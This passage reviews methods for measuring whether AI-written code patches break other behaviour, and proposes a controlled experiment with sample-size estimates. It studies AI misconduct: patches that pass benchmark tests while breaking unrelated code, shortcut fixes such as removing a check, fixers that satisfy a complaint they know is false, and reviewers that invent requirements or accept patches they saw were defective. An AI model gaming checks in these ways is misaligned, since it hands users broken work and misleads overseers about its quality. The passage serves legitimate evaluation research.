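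Checking a patch may cost more than the model calls used to produce it. 1Password's reported cost per attempted security patch excluded confirming that the patch fully closed the vulnerability and preserved the program's behavior. When the company asked AI developers for advice, Anthropic recommended running the patched program instead of only inspecting its code, and having human experts do the final review.

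## How to measure whether a fix has introduced a flaw elsewhere

Measuring disruption requires a substitute for the Ideal program, such as the project's tests, the old version of the program or the record of later repairs. Each misses some damage, and most also produce false positives.

### Rerunning the old tests

The simplest method is to run every test that passed before the patch and count those that now fail. A failure is good evidence of a regression unless the test is flaky, meaning it can both pass and fail on the same code. Running the test several times on both versions usually shows whether it is flaky.

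Evaluators don't always use all the tests they have. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches by three leading agents of the time. All had passed the check in SWE-bench Verified, which ran only the test files the developers had changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran the projects' other tests too, 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the developers' patch passed. One Django patch, for example, changed how the program encoded data in an older format, and an existing function could apparently no longer decode it.

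A language model can write tests for behavior that existing tests don't cover, but it usually has to infer the correct results from the program itself, and the program may be wrong.

### Tests that lock in a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this goes wrong. They planted small faults, such as an inverted condition, in the code of 145 pull requests to three Python projects. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then wrote a regression test for each faulty version without seeing the correct one. The table shows the results of running these tests on both versions.

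| Result | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on the faulty code, failed on the correct code | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Failed on the faulty code, passed on the correct code | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Passed on both | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Failed on both | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

The tests in the first row help keep the fault in place, because they fail when someone later corrects the code. For example, one fault planted in SciPy inverted a check for a missing setting, and the generated test required the program to raise an error when called with its default settings. 83% to 91% of these tests still accepted their fault at the end of the project history that the researchers followed.

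The usual rule for accepting generated tests makes this worse. Tools keep a test only if it passes on the code the model was given, so they discard any test that reveals a fault. The tests in the second row exist only because Charoosaei and colleagues kept tests that still failed after the model had used its six turns. The rates are uncertain (the 95% interval for SciPy is 8.4% to 26.2%), and they could differ with real faults or a stronger model.

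Tests based on a patched program's behavior can pass even when the patch has broken something. Tests based on the old program may instead require the original flaw, so that a good repair counts as a regression. It is safer to write the tests from a specification, before any patch exists.

### Comparing the old and new versions

Running the same inputs through the old and new versions, as Gu and colleagues did, is called differential testing. Testers don't need to know the right answer at first. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) counts a difference if the outputs differ, only one version raises an error, or the two raise different types of error. It reruns each test on both versions and discards the test if either result changes. It found differences in 78.2% of 463 pull requests.

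Most of these differences were probably intended, since a fix has to change something. Hu and colleagues looked more closely at 70 pull requests for which two versions of an earlier tool had found no difference. A language model classified seven as regressions, and the researchers confirmed five of those.

*Testora* (2025) gives a model the developer's description of a change to help it tell intended effects from accidental ones. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles*, go further by having a model list the behaviors that should change and those that should stay the same, then write tests for both. In one of their examples, from the video downloader yt-dlp, a patch meant to handle broken Vimeo links in Patreon posts checked each link before using it. The check didn't support the special form in which the program stored these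 links, so it rejected working ones too. A test with a broken link would have passed, but the model had listed downloading from working links as a behavior to preserve, and a test of that behavior exposed the regression.

With its better model, the tool flagged 49 of 77 pull requests known to have caused regressions, but also 34 of 77 that seemed clean. Regressions are less common in ordinary use, so a much larger share of warnings would be false. If 5% of changes caused a regression, the same rates would give about 32 correct warnings and 420 false ones per 1,000 changes. Fu and colleagues recommend that developers review the warnings before acting on them. In a trial on 1,459 recently merged pull requests, the tool led to nine reproducible bug candidates, and maintainers confirmed eight.

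### Comparing with the developers' patch

Wang and colleagues' tool, PatchDiff, uses differential testing to compare an AI patch with the developers' patch for the same issue. It finds functions that lead to the patched code, then prompts a model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to filter out flaky tests.

PatchDiff found different behavior in 29.6% of the patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

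| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something unrelated to the issue | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unnecessary change to behavior | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a clear mistake | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

One of the 11 was a patch for SymPy, a mathematics library that does not allow points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy wrongly rejected ordinary points as well. The patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which fixed the reported error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

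If the sample is typical, about 4% of passing patches broke something unrelated (11/77 of 29.6%). Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% were wrong in some way. Both figures could be too low, because the issue reports were too vague to settle two thirds of the cases and the tests GPT-4o mini wrote probably missed some differences.

An AI patch can behave differently from the developers' patch without having broken anything. The developers may have also repaired an old fault that the AI patch left alone, or they may have changed something unnecessarily. Only running the original program can show whether the AI patch introduced the flaw. In the SymPy example, the original program rejected imaginary coordinates and the AI-patched version didn't, so the AI patch introduced the flaw.

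### Counting warnings

Static analysis can examine code that no test runs, and Sajadi and colleagues used it to look for new vulnerabilities after a patch. But the number of warnings is a very weak indicator of whether code is safe. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran seven configurations of three popular tools on 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code. The chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable version had more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half, was between 49.5% and 52.6%, about the same as a coin toss.

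Matching individual warnings before and after the patch works better than comparing totals, but is still error-prone. In HAProxy, which distributes web traffic among servers, a tool gave the same warning before and after a security fix. The fix was unrelated to the warning but moved the flagged line from 57 to 64. Matching by line number would wrongly count one flaw removed and one added. Li (2021), in *A Better Approach to Track the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, found that the leading matching method was only 66.9% precise, and raised precision to 90.0%.

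Some vulnerabilities build up over several changes that each look harmless. In *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026), two static analysis tools missed 13 of 15 such vulnerabilities when they scanned one change at a time, and still missed 11 when they scanned the full code.

### Tracing later fixes to their origin

Researchers can also wait for users to find the damage, then trace each later bug fix back to the change that caused the bug. The standard method is the SZZ algorithm, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It has three steps:

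1. Find the changes that fixed bugs, usually by linking the project's history to its bug reports.
2. For each line that a fix removed or altered, look up the change that last touched that line. These changes are the suspects.
3. Discard suspects that could not have caused the bug, such as most changes made after someone had reported it.

The calendar program shows how this can fail. Patch B stopped treating century years as leap years, which broke the year 2000. Its code might look like this:

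```
if year % 100 == 0:
    return False
return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a developer later fixes the result for the year 2000 by changing the first line to `if year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0:`. SZZ traces the old line to Patch B and correctly identifies that patch as the source of the flaw. But the developer could instead add a new rule above these lines for years divisible by 400. That fix works equally well, but it removes no lines, so SZZ has nothing to trace and identifies no patch.

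SZZ can also blame the wrong change. If a patch renames a variable throughout a file, it becomes the last change to touch every line containing that name. When a later patch fixes an old fault on one of those lines, SZZ would attribute the fault to the renaming patch. Agents that rewrite more code than they need to would be wrongly blamed more often.

*Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of SZZ on 76,046 Linux fixes for which the developers had named the change that caused the bug. Precision and recall were between 0.40 and 0.60 for every version, so roughly half of the changes they flagged had not caused the bug, and they missed roughly half of those that had. In about 17% of cases, SZZ could not trace the bug because the fix removed no lines.

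SZZ also fails when the cause and the repair are in different files, because it searches only the history of the repaired lines. This is a serious weakness for measuring damage elsewhere. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SZZ cannot find nearly a quarter of the changes that caused Linux bugs, including these cases.

AI agents can now do this tracing much better, because they can read the fix and search the project's history for the commit that introduced the bug. In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026), agents reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 on a sample of Linux bugs, compared with 0.64 for the best method from 2025 and 0.54 for the original SZZ. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found agents' changes slightly less likely to cause bugs, but they used a standard SZZ implementation, so their study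 would be worth repeating with an agent doing the tracing.

No tracing method can find a bug that nobody has fixed yet. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020), a study of 19 Apache projects, found that these dormant bugs distort predictions of where bugs will occur, and that leaving out the most recent releases reduces the distortion. AI patches are nearly all recent, so more of their bugs will go uncounted than in older human code, and the patches will seem less buggy than they are.

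### Old flaws that look new

The most direct way to look for new flaws is to review the patched work again, but the second review will also find old flaws that the first one missed. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and each review finds a random half of the flaws present. The first review finds 10, and a model fixes all 10 without breaking anything. The second review then finds about five of the remaining 10. These five weren't on the first list, so the fixes appear to have introduced them.

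Language models' reviews of the same code vary so much that a second scan of unchanged code would seem to reveal many new flaws. *SWR-Bench* (2025) had one model review the same changes five times, and only 27 of its correct findings appeared in all five reviews. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), by a company that sells security scanning, models that spotted a known vulnerability in at least one of five identical scans reported it in all five 85% of the time. Of their other reports, which may include false alarms, only 14% appeared in every scan.

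Telling the reviewer what happened earlier doesn't reliably solve this. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) describes models that, over several rounds of review, labeled defects that developers had fixed as new and stopped tracking others that were only partly fixed.

The same reviewer must therefore also examine the unpatched version again, with the same instructions and without knowing which version it is. In the example, this review would find about 10 flaws, including five that were not on the first list. The review of the patched version also found five, so there is no sign that the patch introduced flaws. If it had found eight, about three of them would be due to the patch, and the patch would have introduced about six in total, since each review finds only half of the flaws.

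Whenever a finding comes with an input that triggers it, running that input on the old version gives a more direct answer. For other findings, two independent reviewers can help to estimate how many flaws remain, using a method that *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) calls capture–recapture. If one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and six are the same, the estimated total is

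12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 flaws, so about four remain unfound. If both reviewers tend to notice the same flaws, as the two Qwen models did, this estimate will be too low.

A reviewer can also find a defect and still accept the patch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku, in one setting, accepted 28 wrong patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A study that recorded only the verdicts would count all 28 as failures to notice the defect.

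### An experiment to decide between the three views

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by planting the flaws themselves. They would start with programs that work well and have written specifications, plant four flaws in each, and tell the fixer about only one. Because they would know which flaws are old, they could measure how often a reviewer mistakes an old flaw for a new one, and whether the fixer repairs flaws that nobody mentioned.

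The main comparison would be between four kinds of instructions, assigned at random. For the calendar program, they might look like this:

| Group | What the fixer sees |
|---|---|
| Complaint alone | "February 1900 has 29 days." |
| Complaint and goal | The same complaint, plus "The calendar should follow the Gregorian rules." |
| Complaint and behaviors to preserve | The same complaint, plus "2000 and 2400 must stay leap years." |
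| False complaint | "February 2000 should have 28 days." |

In every group, the fixer could read and run the program, and would either make one edit or leave it alone. Gao and colleagues found that extra text can itself prompt unnecessary edits, so researchers should add neutral text to the shorter instructions until all are the same length.

False complaints are easy to collect because AI reviewers produce them naturally. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes models that reject correct code after inventing requirements or predicting failures without evidence. The experiment should use only complaints that the fixer could disprove by running the program or reading its specification, since an honest fixer might reasonably trust a complaint it had no way to disprove.

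Researchers would measure the damage with held-out tests, written from the specification before any edits. They would run the tests on the version with the planted flaws and again on the edited version, and count any test that passed before and failed afterwards as a disruption. They would report damage separately for behaviors that the preservation list named and those it left out, because the list partly reveals what the tests will check. Like Xiang and colleagues, they should judge the final program instead of comments about it, and count repairs and new faults separately.

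Researchers can also use the same edits to measure how much checks help. Before the experiment, they would choose a set of visible tests to act as a gate, with different inputs from the held-out tests. Afterwards, they would replace every edit that fails the gate with the unedited program and recalculate the results. When each program is edited only once, the new results are exactly what a real gate would have produced.

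People who did not know the instructions would then sort the harmful edits into shortcuts, such as removing a check or handling only the reported input, and other mistakes. These are the results that would favor each view:

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| Listing behaviors to preserve prevents much of the damage, but stating the goal makes little difference | Ordinary maintenance error |
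| Human programmers given the same instructions do similar damage of similar kinds | Ordinary maintenance error |
| The gate stops most of the damage in every group and loses few repairs | Net improvement under good checks |
| Stating the goal prevents much of the damage, and most of the edits it prevents were shortcuts | Optimization against the complaint |
| The fixer confirms that a complaint is false but edits the program to satisfy it anyway | Optimization against the complaint |

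The result of stating the goal is the most useful for distinguishing ordinary error from optimization against the complaint. A sentence about Gregorian rules gives a model almost no information about what depends on the code, so it shouldn't help much if the new flaws come from lacking that knowledge. It could still help by clarifying a vague complaint, so the type of edit matters too. The result of providing the list is less informative by itself because the list both supplies knowledge and broadens the task.

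The experiment might well support more than one view. Good checks can reduce damage whatever its cause, and a model may make mistakes when fixing hard flaws and take shortcuts on others. For example, if the gate rejected most harmful edits but let shortcuts through, the result would partly support both the second and third views.

A single edit can't show whether pressure builds up over time. A second stage could run the same groups for several rounds and track the repair rate, the damage rate, and the gap between visible and held-out scores. A net score such as EvoScore would hide some of the damage.

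### How many fixes it would take

Damage is fairly rare, so small experiments will usually miss real differences. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of fixes that cause a disruption in two groups, and let p be their average. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, each group needs

n = (1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

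Distinguishing a disruption rate of 5% from one of 10% requires about 435 fixes per group, or 1,740 across all four groups. The number of fixes needed rises quickly as the difference between the rates shrinks.

| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Fixes needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,471 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,319 |

Comparing three groups with the complaint-alone group means running three tests, each of which could produce a significant result by chance. A simple correction for this raises the required sample size from 435 to about 580 per group.

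The fixes must also be independent, so 10 attempts at the same flaw don't count as 10 fixes. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes an experiment on AI code review that ran each setup three times on each of eight cases with planted defects. One setup found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. If the 24 runs were independent, the difference would be significant (p = 0.017). But the three runs of a case tended to have the same outcome, and treating each case as one unit raised p to 0.0625. Kwon concluded that the study had not shown a difference.

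If each program contributed m fixes whose outcomes had a correlation of ρ, the required number of fixes would be multiplied by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 fixes per program and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so each group would need about 1,610 fixes instead of 435. Using more programs is better than taking more fixes from each one. Giving the same program to all four groups, in separate sessions, would also help, because a fragile program would affect every group equally.

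Researchers should also run the groups at the same time and in random order. In Kwon's study, two setups had identical instructions for the first pass, but the model found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs with one setup and 20 with the other. Chance could explain the difference, but Kwon had not checked that the model version and settings stayed the same.

### The same experiment with documents

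For a report or an essay, human judges would have to replace the tests. Researchers could start with well-sourced documents and plant errors such as a wrong figure, a missing qualification or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The complaint would mention only one error. The goal might be to help a city council choose between two bus routes, and the preservation list would name claims that must keep their meaning. A false complaint might say that a claim has no source when it has one.

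Before anyone edits a document, two people would list the claims it needs to make and the evidence for each. After the edit, judges would mark each claim as intact, weakened, missing or wrong. They would not know the editor's instructions, and each judge would see only one version of a document. This would catch an editor who satisfied a complaint about evidence by deleting the claim or making it too vague to be wrong.

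Checking a list of claims can't fully show whether a document serves its purpose, so other readers could also try to use it, for example by choosing a bus route and explaining why. If more readers misunderstood the costs after the edit, the edit would have done harm even if the report kept every claim.

Judges' mistakes add up over a long document. If a judge wrongly marks 3% of intact claims as damaged, a document with 50 intact claims has a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring two judges to agree would cut this to about 4% if their mistakes were unrelated, but ambiguous sentences will probably mislead both. The judges should therefore also assess unedited copies, mixed in with the edited documents, so that researchers can measure the false alarm rate and allow for it.

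The judges would need 1,740 hours to read 435 documents in each of four groups, with two judges per document and half an hour per reading, not counting the unedited copies. A first study might test only for a larger difference, such as 10% against 20%, which would require 199 documents per group and about 800 hours.
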